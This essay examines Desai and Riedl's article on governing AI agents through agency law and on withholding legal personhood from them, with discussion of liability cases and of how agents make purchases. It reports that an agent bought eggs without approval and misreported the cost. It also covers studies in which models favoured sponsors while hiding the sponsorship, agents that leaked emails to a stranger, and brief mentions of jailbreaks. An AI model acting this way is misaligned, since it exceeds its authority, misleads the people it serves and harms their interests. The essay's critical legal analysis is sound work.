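# Desai and Riedl's "Responsible AI Agents": Governing AI Agents Without Legal Personhood

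## Before 2025: who answers for what software does?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user by acting on other systems. It can book a trip, for example, rather than just draft an itinerary as a chatbot would. Today's agents are usually built on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. In February 2025, Deven R. Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark O. Riedl, a computer scientist, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, posted *Responsible AI Agents*, a draft article on how to govern such software. A revised version came out in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026 as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*.

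The later title is a little misleading, because Desai and Riedl do not want courts to apply agency law, the law on one person acting for another, to software. They treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and they look mainly to software engineering for ways to do this. They think people should answer for what AI agents do, and that programs should not become legal persons.

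### Agency law and the urgent document

The standard American reference on agency law is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out the rules that courts have made. An agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Anyone else the agent deals with is a third party.

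Desai and Riedl explain the rest with an example. At 3 p.m., a boss hands an assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss gives the address and the deadline, says it is urgent, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx overnight for $150, when UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. Did the assistant have authority to spend the extra money?

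The assistant probably had actual authority to use FedEx. Actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the principal did not spell out but the agent reasonably believes the principal wanted. The test is whether a reasonable person in the assistant's position, knowing what the assistant knew, would have thought the boss consented. The boss stressed urgency, set no price limit and left the method open, and FedEx is an ordinary choice. If the boss had asked for the cheapest service that arrives on time, the assistant probably would not have had that authority.

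If the assistant acted within authority and paid the $150 personally, the boss must repay it and cover any legal costs arising from the errand. An agent who exceeds that authority loses this protection.

Authority determines what an agent may do, and the duty of loyalty requires the agent to put the principal's interests first in everything done for the principal. An assistant who chose FedEx to collect reward points on a personal account would have a loyalty problem even if the document arrived at 8:55. The law imposes this general duty because no principal can list every wish in advance. Agents must also use reasonable care, pass on what they learn in the job, and keep the principal's property separate from their own. A disloyal agent can lose pay already earned and may owe punitive damages.

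The third party needs protection too. If principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, people would have little reason to deal with agents. So when an agent has authority and discloses the principal, the contract binds the principal and the third party, but not the agent. If the agent hides the principal's existence or identity, the contract binds the agent as well. A seller who doesn't know who the principal is can judge only the agent's ability to pay, and the agent is the one who could most easily have told the seller.

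### Product liability, and software's awkward place in it

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, such as an exploding kettle, often without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person does not need to show an agency relationship. American law sorts defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bad weld in one kettle out of ten thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so even kettles made as planned have it. To identify one, courts commonly weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a danger.

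Software fits this scheme badly. Copies of a program are normally identical, so manufacturing defects like the bad weld rarely arise, and the plaintiff has to find a flaw in the design. In older programs, an engineer could in principle trace the error because the program had a bounded set of responses. Desai and Riedl note that an agent built on a language model has no such limit, since it could output any sentence the language allows. American courts have also long disagreed about whether software, which customers mostly license or use as a service, is a product at all.

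The European Parliament made a similar complaint about robots in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members objected that the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered only manufacturing defects, as they read it, and required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. They added that robots learning from their own experience would behave in ways their makers could not foresee.

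Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, a further limit that matters more for AI agents than for robots. In one of Desai and Riedl's hypotheticals, a sales program sells a firm's product for half its value, a mistake that injures no one and damages no property. The firm has to seek a remedy under its contract with the software company, whose terms of service will probably disclaim perfect operation.

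### Legal personhood

Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity hold rights, owe duties, own property and be sued in its own name. A familiar nonhuman example is the corporation, which can own a warehouse, sign a lease and take on debts that creditors normally cannot collect from its shareholders. It needs people to do any of this. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan traces that dependence through two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers. She writes that each has acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace.

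Only a person can be a principal or an agent in law, and the Restatement does not treat a computer program as a person. Under comment e to section 1.04, a program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It is an instrumentality of whoever uses it, in the same class as an animal or an inanimate object.

The drafters limited this description of programs to "at present". In the note *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Duke law student Dalton Powell used that qualification to argue that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, and that systems able to cope with unforeseen events deserve recognition as persons for the purposes of agency law. As a fallback, Powell suggested law professor Shawn Bayern's device, a limited liability company with no human members, run by a program. The company is a legal person, so the program gains personhood indirectly. Powell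 conceded that state legislatures could close that route by amending their company statutes.

### Proposals and alarms, 2011 to 2024

Powell was building on a larger work, Samir Chopra and Laurence F. White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt still calls it the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Chopra and White saw little to gain from denying legal personality to highly independent software. Desai and Riedl cite the book for the stronger claim that the law will eventually need to embrace personhood for such programs.

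The motive for treating programs as agents was practical. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, presented legal agency for programs chiefly as a way to protect their users and the people who deal with them, since a well-developed body of law would then cover both. When a program makes a mistaken purchase, the order counts as the user's own if the program is merely a tool. If the program is an agent, a court can ask whether the order was within its authority, as with the $150 courier, and the user has some chance of escaping an absurd order. The seller could still hold the user to anything the user had led the seller to believe the program was allowed to do.

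The European Parliament considered personhood for robots as a way to compensate for the damage they cause. In a resolution of February 2017, it asked the European Commission to study possible rules for robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. That phrase became the best-known part of the resolution, which was much more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members wrote that, for the present, responsibility had to lie with a human. They also defined a smart robot as having at least a minor physical body, which would exclude an AI agent that exists only as software on a server.

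Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law at Harvard, was more interested in controlling the software than in its legal status. In his July 2024 Atlantic article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, he imagined a student asking an agent for help coping with a boring class and the agent phoning in a bomb threat. He also imagined agents joining online games and fan forums and slowly introducing a political agenda. In an October 2024 podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, he worried about agents that are connected to shops and markets and can place orders unattended. A request for pizza, for example, might lead an agent to order a thousand.

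Besides the bomb-threat thought experiment, Zittrain had real cases of programs that people started and then stopped watching. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one internet machine to the next, and it spread much further than he had intended. Years later, two booksellers on Amazon each used a simple rule to price the same used book. The first always charged about 1% less than the second. The second always charged about 30% more than the first, and probably did not own a copy but planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.3) every round, which takes a $20 book past $2 million in fewer than fifty rounds. Zittrain recalled an asking price of about $2.4 million.

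No AI was involved, which supports Zittrain's case that two unattended programs reacting to each other are enough to cause trouble. He was worried because such trouble arises between organisations, where no one has the job of preventing it. He wanted machines to get the user's approval before acting in the world, but he doubted this remedy almost at once because people click through permission requests without reading them.

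Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, took up the narrower legal problem that much of the law depends on what someone intended, and a language model has no intentions. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for instance, has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. If a user asks a model for a list of someone's crimes and the model invents some, a claim that depends on intentions fails, and whoever uses AI in place of a person gains immunity from such claims.

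Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both of Yale Law School, would close the gap with objective standards. Courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and would hold the people behind it to reasonable care, or to a stricter standard where a human doing the same job would face one. A firm that uses a program for fiduciary work would owe its clients the highest care, just as it would if a human did the work. For the invented crimes, they prefer to compare the program to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material with care, test the system, filter its output and keep updating it, and could not use a warning label to excuse a bad design.

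Desai and Riedl object that talk of risky agents and presumed intentions encourages readers to see human capacities in software. The objection is mostly to vocabulary, since Ayres and Balkin write plainly that the programs "are not the responsible actors", as Desai and Riedl acknowledge in a footnote. The larger difference is in the remedy. Ayres and Balkin rely on liability to change how companies build AI, while Desai and Riedl put more trust in existing engineering.

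### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Courts had decided very little of this. In October 2024, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still listed the "state of mind" of AI agents, their legal personhood and the application of principal-agent rules as likely points of contention. The ruling that Desai and Riedl discuss, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia.

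Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

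Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". That famous description was his interpretation of the argument, as the airline never explicitly claimed that its chatbot was a person. The argument was weak even if the chatbot counted as an agent, because a company is generally liable for what its human representatives tell customers in the course of their work.

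Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had misled Moffatt, who reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The chatbot was simply part of the website, and it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page. Nor did Rivers see why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and 812.02 in all with interest and fees. (His sums contain two ten-dollar slips, both against Moffatt; the fares and charges he lists give damages of 670.88.)

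He did not need agency law, product liability or a theory of personhood to reach his decision. The case was also easy on its facts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program its chatbot was, and the chatbot had only given a wrong answer, while a human, Moffatt, bought the tickets.

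## February 2025: the draft's case against agency law and personhood for software

Desai and Riedl's February 2025 draft is about software that, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, buys things. It argues that agency law and legal personhood are the wrong tools for governing AI agents, and that engineers and merchants have already built barriers against most of the trouble people fear from them.

### Why agency law does not transfer

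Computer scientists have their own theory of agents, which Desai and Riedl take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A programmer gives the agent an objective, and the agent picks the action with the best expected score on that objective, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This works for a chess program that can only see the board and move the pieces. If it could do more, the same program might distract its opponent and make an illegal move while still pursuing the goal its programmer set. A self-driving car whose only goal is safety could stay in the garage. Programmers can't write down everything that matters once an agent leaves the lab, and the law recognizes implied authority because bosses can't write down everything for their human agents either.

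So the two fields start from the same problem. Desai and Riedl set out in a table where they part, and they kept it almost unchanged in the published article. Its main rows come to this:

| Question | Software agent, in computer science | Human agent, in law |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the relationship? | Someone builds the program and sets an objective; often someone else puts it to use | Both sides consent, and the agent accepts the principal's control |
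| Can instructions cover everything out in the world? | No | No |
| Can the principal insist on information? | Yes, and the agent has little room to disobey | Yes, but the agent has great room to disobey |
| What follows if the agent exceeds its authority? | Nothing, in the standard theory | The agent may owe on the deal, lose pay and face punitive damages |
| Does it matter whether third parties know about the principal? | Not in the standard theory | Yes |
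| Can the system require that third parties know who the principal is and how far the authority goes? | Yes, with tools from outside the theory | No, it relies on good behaviour and fear of liability |

Desai and Riedl draw three reasons from the comparison. One is that an agency relationship requires consent, which software can't give. This is correct as a matter of law, and the Restatement says much the same about programs. But a court can bind a user to whatever her program buys by treating the program as her tool, which requires nothing from the program. The lack of consent therefore shows that the program is not a legal agent, but not that courts should never borrow a particular agency rule, such as the reasonable-belief test for implied authority, when deciding who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

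The part of agency law that punishes the agent fails for software. The law disciplines human agents by threatening them with lost pay, damages and sometimes prison, none of which deters a program. Developers do train models with numerical rewards, some of them negative, but Desai and Riedl warn against reading a low score as pain. A court judgment also comes long after the training. Still, much of agency law puts pressure on the principal. A company that must honour the contracts its agents make has a reason to supervise them, whether they are employees or programs.

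The remaining reason concerns third parties. The law gets human agents to reveal whom they work for by making them liable if they don't, and Desai and Riedl argue that this threat doesn't work on software either. Software also has no money to pay a seller, but that isn't their point. Their argument is the one about penalties again, seen from the seller's side. In the table's last row, they claim an advantage for software, because online payment systems can check a buyer more reliably than a seller can check a human agent's word. This is only partly right, because a card check shows that the card is good but not how far the user's permission went.

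### The slide towards personhood

The case against personhood is mostly a prediction. Desai and Riedl argue that if the law uses agency rules to keep software within bounds, society will end up treating the software as a legal person, or at least relying too much on agency principles to work out liability. Companies will then seek to limit their own liability for what their "agents" do. Desai and Riedl offer three pieces of evidence. Chopra and White's book moves from agency to personhood. Air Canada's defence, which they call "quite predictable", looks like an early attempt to limit liability in this way. The corporation is a precedent because, in their account, limited liability and economic theories about managers have together weakened managers' duties until profit is the only goal left.

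This makes the slide from agency to personhood conceivable, and it shows that some scholars would welcome it. Powell's note made the same move. But courts had not, and the one tribunal in the evidence rejected the idea.

Ordinary agency law holds companies responsible for their agents, so calling a chatbot an agent gives the company no protection. To protect the company, a court or legislature would also have to limit liability to the program, as company statutes keep a corporation's debts from reaching its shareholders. Desai and Riedl fear this outcome but do not explain who would take that further step, or why the word "agent" would lead them to.

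The fear is still reasonable, because a company could shift its debts to a program that has legal personality but no money. But Desai and Riedl do not consider personhood backed by money, such as through the compulsory insurance and compensation funds that the European Parliament listed alongside electronic persons. An injured customer might recover more from an insured program than from a bankrupt start-up.

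### How a model buys something

Zittrain wrote that agents able to take and carry out shopping orders "should give us pause". Desai and Riedl disagree, because an agent can't buy anything unless the seller's systems cooperate. Merchants have long used letters of credit and insurance to trade with distant strangers, and online shops have added their own protections. Desai and Riedl give an example from 2009, when one of them ordered two DVDs from an outside seller on Amazon and never received them. He worried that a dishonest seller now had his card number, until Amazon's representative explained that the company never gives card numbers to sellers. An AI agent that shops has to use the same arrangements.

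In practice, it does this through APIs. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format for one program to send requests to another and get answers. A language model produces only text, so it cannot look up the weather on its own. Its developer therefore adds a description of a weather tool to the system prompt, which is hidden text that accompanies whatever the user types. The description gives the tool's name, purpose and the inputs it needs, here a city and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit.

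When a user asks for the temperature in Atlanta, the model writes a line in the required format with the tool's name and "Atlanta, GA". Desai and Riedl explain in the published article that the software around the model catches this line before the user sees it, calls the weather service and puts the result into the reply. If the prompt doesn't describe the tool, the model has no information that it exists.

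Placing an order changes something in the outside world, unlike looking up a temperature, and computer scientists call such a change a side effect. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user, Marla, who wants the best record player under $500. Her agent, Orion, queries a search engine and then the APIs of several shops, which return products, ratings and prices. It shows Marla a few options, recommends one at $399 plus tax and asks for her approval.

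She agrees. Orion sends the shop her card details and credentials, and the shop's system contacts her bank's system. The bank adds the debt to her account and transfers the money, and a warehouse ships the machine. As a precaution, Marla could also have her bank alert her to any transaction above $250. If she regrets the purchase, she can contest it through a chargeback, in which the card company reverses the payment.

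This goes well because Marla gave her approval, a step Desai and Riedl credit to Orion being "sensibly designed and trained". The APIs would have transmitted the order just as well if Orion had skipped that step.

Their other example is a better test because the agent makes a mistake. Marla, now an absent-minded historian, tells an agent called Dromedary to acquire any references to an obscure theory of evolutionary biology, but sets no maximum price. Dromedary finds a rare book listed at $24 million because two pricing programs have driven up each other's prices, as in the real case that Zittrain recalled (he remembered about a tenth of that figure). Dromedary places the order. The shop's system passes the charge to Marla's card company, which declines it because it exceeds her credit limit, and Dromedary reports that the purchase failed.

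So the credit limit does stop a bad purchase here without anyone watching. But the limit reflects how much the card company is willing to lend Marla, while her agent's authority depends on how much she wanted to spend. If her limit is $10,000 and the pricing programs have only reached $9,000, the card company may well approve the charge, and Marla will have bought a $9,000 book. Desai and Riedl add that the $24 million order would probably set off a fraud alert as well, but a fraud alert is another filter for strange purchases and not much help with ordinary-looking ones that the user didn't want.

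Desai and Riedl also rely on incentives. If an agent's purchases lead to too many returns and chargebacks, shops and banks can refuse to deal with it, and the company behind it faces what Desai and Riedl call "ecommerce ex-communication". This threat should work against errors that customers notice and bother to contest.

### Thirty-one dollars for a dozen eggs

An AI agent had already made a purchase that no credit limit would catch. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler described a week with Operator, which OpenAI had released that January. He told it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins to search the grocery sites, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards he had saved there.

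Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip and fees for priority, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43.

Fowler had told Operator to find eggs but never to buy any. Under agency law, a human assistant who did this would probably have had no actual authority and might have had to pay for the eggs. None of the barriers in the Marla examples applied, because the account was Fowler's, the card was valid and the sum was far below any likely credit limit. Only Operator's confirmation step could have stopped the order. OpenAI had promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the agent "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. It admitted to Fowler that Operator had made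 a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The episode also counts against the table's claim that software has "little room to disobey" when its principal insists on information. Operator made the purchase without asking permission, then reported the total as $19.68.

Desai and Riedl cite the article about the eggs. They answer in a footnote that Fowler got a notification from his card and so could have cancelled the order or started a chargeback. Perhaps he could, but that safeguard depends on the customer happening to look at his phone in time. They do not discuss whether a bank would treat an order placed through a customer's own login as unauthorised.

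Operator also poses a problem for the API argument because it reads screenshots and types, clicks and scrolls like a person, so it can act on websites, in OpenAI's words, "without requiring custom API integrations". A model is fairly easy to contain if it can reach only the tools its developer has described, but an agent with a browser can reach almost anything its user can.

Desai and Riedl concede this and rely instead on authentication, since websites can still make users prove who they are. That is a sensible defence against strangers and bot farms, but it does nothing about an agent that the user has logged in.

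### Value alignment and the cost of computing

For harms that don't involve payments, such as a bomb threat or a smear campaign, Desai and Riedl rely mainly on value alignment, which is training that makes a model's behaviour fit human aims and values. Developers usually sum up these aims and values as "helpful, honest, harmless". Desai and Riedl describe value alignment as the second of two stages.

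In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and it picks up abusive language and bomb-making instructions in the process. In the second, people or another language model score the model's answers to sample prompts. A separate program learns to predict those scores, and developers use its predictions to adjust the model so that it is more likely to give highly rated answers.

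Desai and Riedl conclude that the leading commercial models would probably refuse a direct instruction to plan a bomb threat. A user would have to jailbreak the model by writing a prompt that gets around its training, which takes intent and skill. Even then, the agent would need a way to make the call. The best-known telephone API services, such as Twilio, require an account, which leaves a trail.

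This is a good reply to the worry about malicious users, at least those without much skill. It is weaker against Zittrain's hypothetical, in which the agent chose a bomb threat that the student never requested. Training a model to refuse bad requests is easier to check than training it never to pick a bad way of meeting a harmless one, because nobody can list all the bad ways in advance. Desai and Riedl believe that alignment makes both failures unlikely, but they ran no tests of their own. By their own description, the training only changes probabilities, so even rare failures matter when millions of people use the same agent. Training against harmful content also would not have flagged the purchase of Fowler's eggs, which involved nothing violent or defamatory.

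Desai and Riedl use computing costs to answer another of Zittrain's worries, that forgotten agents would keep acting long after anyone needed them. Programs that wait in the background, which programmers call daemons, have existed for a long time. A simple trading program might check a price every 30 seconds and stay idle in between, making 2,880 checks a day at almost no cost.

Language models are much more expensive to run. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of calculations per token rises roughly with the model's size. Desai and Riedl cite estimates that the largest models have over a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI's o3 model used as much as 1,785 kilowatt-hours on a single task in a reasoning benchmark. Companies that host agents therefore have good reason to keep them from running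 all day or to charge for it.

But a dormant agent doesn't need to run all day. Desai and Riedl say that most daemons sleep until something triggers them, and that a language model is inactive until the next prompt arrives. A cheap timer could therefore prompt an expensive model only when a price falls or an email comes in, and waiting would cost next to nothing. The cost argument rules out large numbers of agents that run constantly, but Zittrain was worried about forgotten ones. Desai and Riedl also concede in the draft that users can increasingly run fairly capable open models on their own machines, where no hosting company can shut the models off. In the published article, they dropped the section on computing costs and the conclusion's mention of those costs.

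### Product liability in a few sentences

If agency law is the wrong framework and technical barriers let some losses through, some other body of law has to determine who pays. Early in the draft, Desai and Riedl ask whether the company that designed an AI agent or the user who deployed it is liable when the agent goes wrong. They say they will answer by looking closely at how an agent buys a book or books a trip. The account of APIs and card checks that follows explains why losses should be rare but gives no rule for dividing a loss.

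Desai and Riedl discuss product liability mainly near the end, when they consider whether sellers should know that they are dealing with software. If an agent somehow harms a third party, they write, "that issue is better understood as a product liability concern". They add that value alignment could help courts judge such claims, now that the industry treats it as good practice. Their most specific suggestion about liability would reduce it, through safe harbour statutes that protect a company if rigorous tests show that it followed best practice.

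Most of their own examples fall outside even this. The firm whose sales program charges half price has no injury or damaged property to claim for. In the egg case, no third party lost anything, since Instacart got its money. Fowler lost $31.43 that he hadn't agreed to spend, and any claim he had would probably depend on OpenAI's terms of service.

Elsewhere in the draft, Desai and Riedl write that a model that follows the instructions of the company deploying it over those of its user would be that company's agent "in the legal sense of the word". This seems to conflict with their claim that software can't be an agent at all. Taken seriously, the remark would be a reason to make the company pay for losses caused by its instructions, but they use it only to make a point about loyalty.

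Desai and Riedl were less confident about product liability by the time they published the article. They wrote there that harm to third parties is "perhaps better understood" as a matter of product liability, and they expanded that sentence's footnote to add that it is unclear whether product liability for AI software will be robust. They cite a 2014 article by the law professor Derek Bambauer, who noted that a software vendor can disclaim all liability.

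## August 2025 to late 2026: the revised article and its scholarly critics

Riedl and Desai (2025) returned to the subject in August with *AI Agents and the Law*, a conference paper for computer scientists. It identifies four problems that shopping agents can cause. One is the "errant tool," which does something its user didn't want, as when Operator bought the eggs. Another is the "bad tool," which helps a user who means harm. Riedl and Desai thought that value alignment and the ordinary checks of online commerce deal fairly well with both.

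The other two problems come from agency law. An agent may serve the company that deploys it rather than its user, which they called the agentic loyalty problem. A seller may also not know whom an agent is acting for, which they called the disclosure problem. Computer science's textbook theory of agents doesn't cover either problem because it includes only two parties, the program and whoever sets its objective. It leaves out the seller and any company between the user and the program that has its own interests.

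Riedl and Desai proposed that developers add loyalty and disclosure to "helpful, honest, harmless", and the 2026 article makes the same proposal. In the draft, Desai and Riedl had asked whether the three existing values were enough but had not proposed adding these two. They had already set out their main example of disloyalty and their ideas about explanations and safe harbours.

### The $350 record player

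A user tells an agent to buy a record player for under $450. The agent finds one with the right features and pays $350, but another shop sells the same model for $300. The user is $50 worse off and has no way of knowing it. The agent has still behaved well by the usual standards, since it followed the instruction, stayed within the limit and did no visible harm.

Desai and Riedl give two possible reasons for the choice. The agent's company may have a deal with the more expensive shop, perhaps for a commission. Or the agent's training may have led it to give weight to animal cruelty, which that shop has publicly promised to help end.

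Taking the commission is a plain breach by the standards of agency law. Kolt's list of what the duty of loyalty forbids begins with taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions. The example is also realistic, since Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission. At that rate, the agent's company would earn $70 from the $350 sale and nothing from a cheaper shop that pays no commission.

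The animal-cruelty case is harder to call disloyal, because nobody has paid the agent or its company. Later in the article, Desai and Riedl say that buying from a preferred seller could breach implied authority, which seems a better fit. The test would then be whether a reasonable agent could think this buyer was willing to pay $50 extra for the shop's principles. Some buyers would be, but the agent can't learn which ones from general training.

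For evidence that agents might take the company's side, Desai and Riedl turn to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under its "chain of command", a model obeys OpenAI's own platform rules first, then the developer who built a product on the model, and then the user. The developer's instructions usually sit in the hidden system prompt. (The article still relies on this version, although it cites web pages that its authors visited as late as July 2026.)

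In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to steer customers towards the products of a shop called Acme. A customer asks to buy a competitor's product, and the model declines and offers to describe Acme's similar ones. OpenAI approves of this answer, as would most customers, who expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop. In the conference paper, Riedl and Desai rightly distinguish this from the problematic case, in which a platform offers the agent as the user's own shopper while a hidden instruction favours certain sellers.

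Putting the user at the top of the ranking would create other problems. Desai and Riedl point out that the existing ranking lets a company stop its agent from writing defamatory posts, even if the user wants them. They conclude that future training may need "nuances" about when the user's instructions should prevail, which they leave to later research.

In the article, disclosure means telling outsiders that an AI agent is acting for someone. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. A restaurant might want to refuse those bots but accept an agent booking for a regular customer, which it can do only if it can tell them apart. Agency law encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. Disclosure has a downside for users, because a shop that knows it is dealing with software can turn it away, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's agent.

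This kind of disclosure would not help the person buying the record player, who needs to know about the commission. Kolt discusses a duty that would require agents to tell their users about anything that might create a conflict of interest, which would include the commission.

### Testing whether assistants favour sponsors

The loyalty problem was a hypothetical in the draft, but researchers have since measured something close to it. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Cheong, Hua and colleagues report in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, using omissions and slanted descriptions rather than outright lies.

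*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models, ten of them open-source. In the main test, a model helps a user choose a flight, and the sponsored flight costs about twice as much as the alternative. Phi-4-mini-instruct recommended the sponsored flight 17% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 81% of the time. Six of the ten open-source models did so more than 45% of the time.

The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 45%, whereas the original study's figures imply 71% for the same model. The gap suggests that the exact rates depend a good deal on the set-up and on the scoring, which another language model did, so the general finding is more reliable than any one percentage.

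In a second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Phi-4-mini-instruct, which had the lowest rate in the main test, brought up the sponsored flight 23% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. In another test, the user was in financial distress and the sponsor offered payday loans. The two OpenAI models promoted the lender in all 200 runs.

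The results of these tests support Desai and Riedl's worry about the system prompt. A company can make an assistant act against its user's interests with a few hidden lines, and training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness often fails to prevent it. The models were only giving advice, not spending money, and they had instructions to promote the sponsors, so the results don't show that models acquire commercial preferences by themselves.

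*Just Ask for a Table* also found that a user request of about thirty tokens, asking for a table, sharply reduced the sponsored recommendations. This helps suspicious users, but the duty of loyalty exists partly so that a principal doesn't have to think of every such precaution, and most people shopping for a flight won't know that they need one.

### Explanations and safe harbours

An agent could also explain its choices. In Desai and Riedl's version of the courier example, an AI agent sends the urgent document by FedEx and reports only the arrival time, the tracking number and the $150 cost. A better report would add that the agent chose FedEx because the user had stressed urgency and set no price limit. The user could then judge whether the agent had stayed within its authority, and give clearer instructions next time.

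They also want the agent to say this before it does anything irreversible, which they call ex ante explanation. The user could then add a price limit or ask the agent to consider customer ratings. An explanation is more useful than a bare request for confirmation because it lets the user see what the agent has misunderstood, but it takes more of the user's time. An agent that explains and confirms every step is of little use, so they want research on when an agent should ask about the scope of a task at the start and when it should check before acting.

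Desai and Riedl caution that a model's explanation of its action may not match the process that produced the action, and that even its written step-by-step reasoning may be misleading. They doubt that an explanation should imply liability, and they expect that companies will need logs for any lawsuit.

The idea works well in the courier example, where an honest agent has misjudged what its user wants. It helps much less in the commission example, because a model with hidden instructions to favour a seller will probably also follow them when it writes its explanation. In the flight tests, models often left out the sponsorship.

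Safe harbour statutes would give companies a reason to prevent this. Desai and Riedl imagine basing the protection on "rigorous, mathematically provable tests", and suggest that avoiding conflicts of interest may be a clear enough requirement to test. But they also describe language models as black boxes whose behaviour is difficult, if not impossible, to predict from their parameters. Nobody is likely to prove that such a model will never favour a sponsor. A test like the one with the flights gives a rate, and a legislature would have to decide what rate is acceptable and whose test counts. For GPT-4o, the choice of study alone could change that rate from 45% to 71%.

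The conference paper offers two precedents for rewarding companies that make an effort. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeits, and won when the jeweller Tiffany sued it. YouTube built a system to detect copyrighted uploads, and the media company Viacom then limited its lawsuit to material posted before the system existed. Riedl and Desai infer that good practice can shield a company from liability. But a company with a shopping agent would have to police its own commissions rather than its users' misconduct, as eBay and YouTube did.

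### What changed between the draft and the article

The revision changed the presentation more than the proposals. A title about using agency law to "tame" AI agents replaced the draft's *Responsible AI Agents*. In the draft's abstract, Desai and Riedl wrote that AI agents "need not, and should not, be given legal personhood status". The published abstract and conclusion don't mention personhood, but Desai and Riedl still warn against it in the introduction and in the section on the future of AI agents.

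Desai and Riedl introduced agency law in the draft as a poor way to understand or manage AI agents, but borrowed from it later in the same draft. In the article, they treat it from the start as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. This better describes what they had been doing all along, and it explains the new title.

Two parts of the argument became weaker. Desai and Riedl removed the section on computing costs and added the doubt about whether product liability for software will be robust. They also conceded that OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands directly on its user's computer, gets around any barrier that comes from limiting what an agent knows about other APIs. The remaining barriers are mainly authentication and the model's own training.

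Desai and Riedl find an experiment with OpenClaw by Shapira and colleagues (2026) somewhat reassuring because, they say, malicious users initiated all the malicious acts and often had to work hard at it. Cheong and colleagues interpret Shapira's results more pessimistically. They report that agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data, such as bank details and medical records, after a non-owner presented the request as urgent.

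Both accounts can be true, because a person was behind the request. But the agents obeyed a stranger against their owners' interests. Desai and Riedl's record player example doesn't cover this kind of disloyalty, because no company had given the agents a reason to favour anyone.

### Whose agent is it?

Deborah DeMott, a law professor and the sole Reporter for the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency*, gave Desai and Riedl feedback on their article. They credit her with the point that legal agency extends the principal's legal personality, whereas a software agent is only a tool that extends the user's capacity. In her forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, she describes such software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the legal agent of neither.

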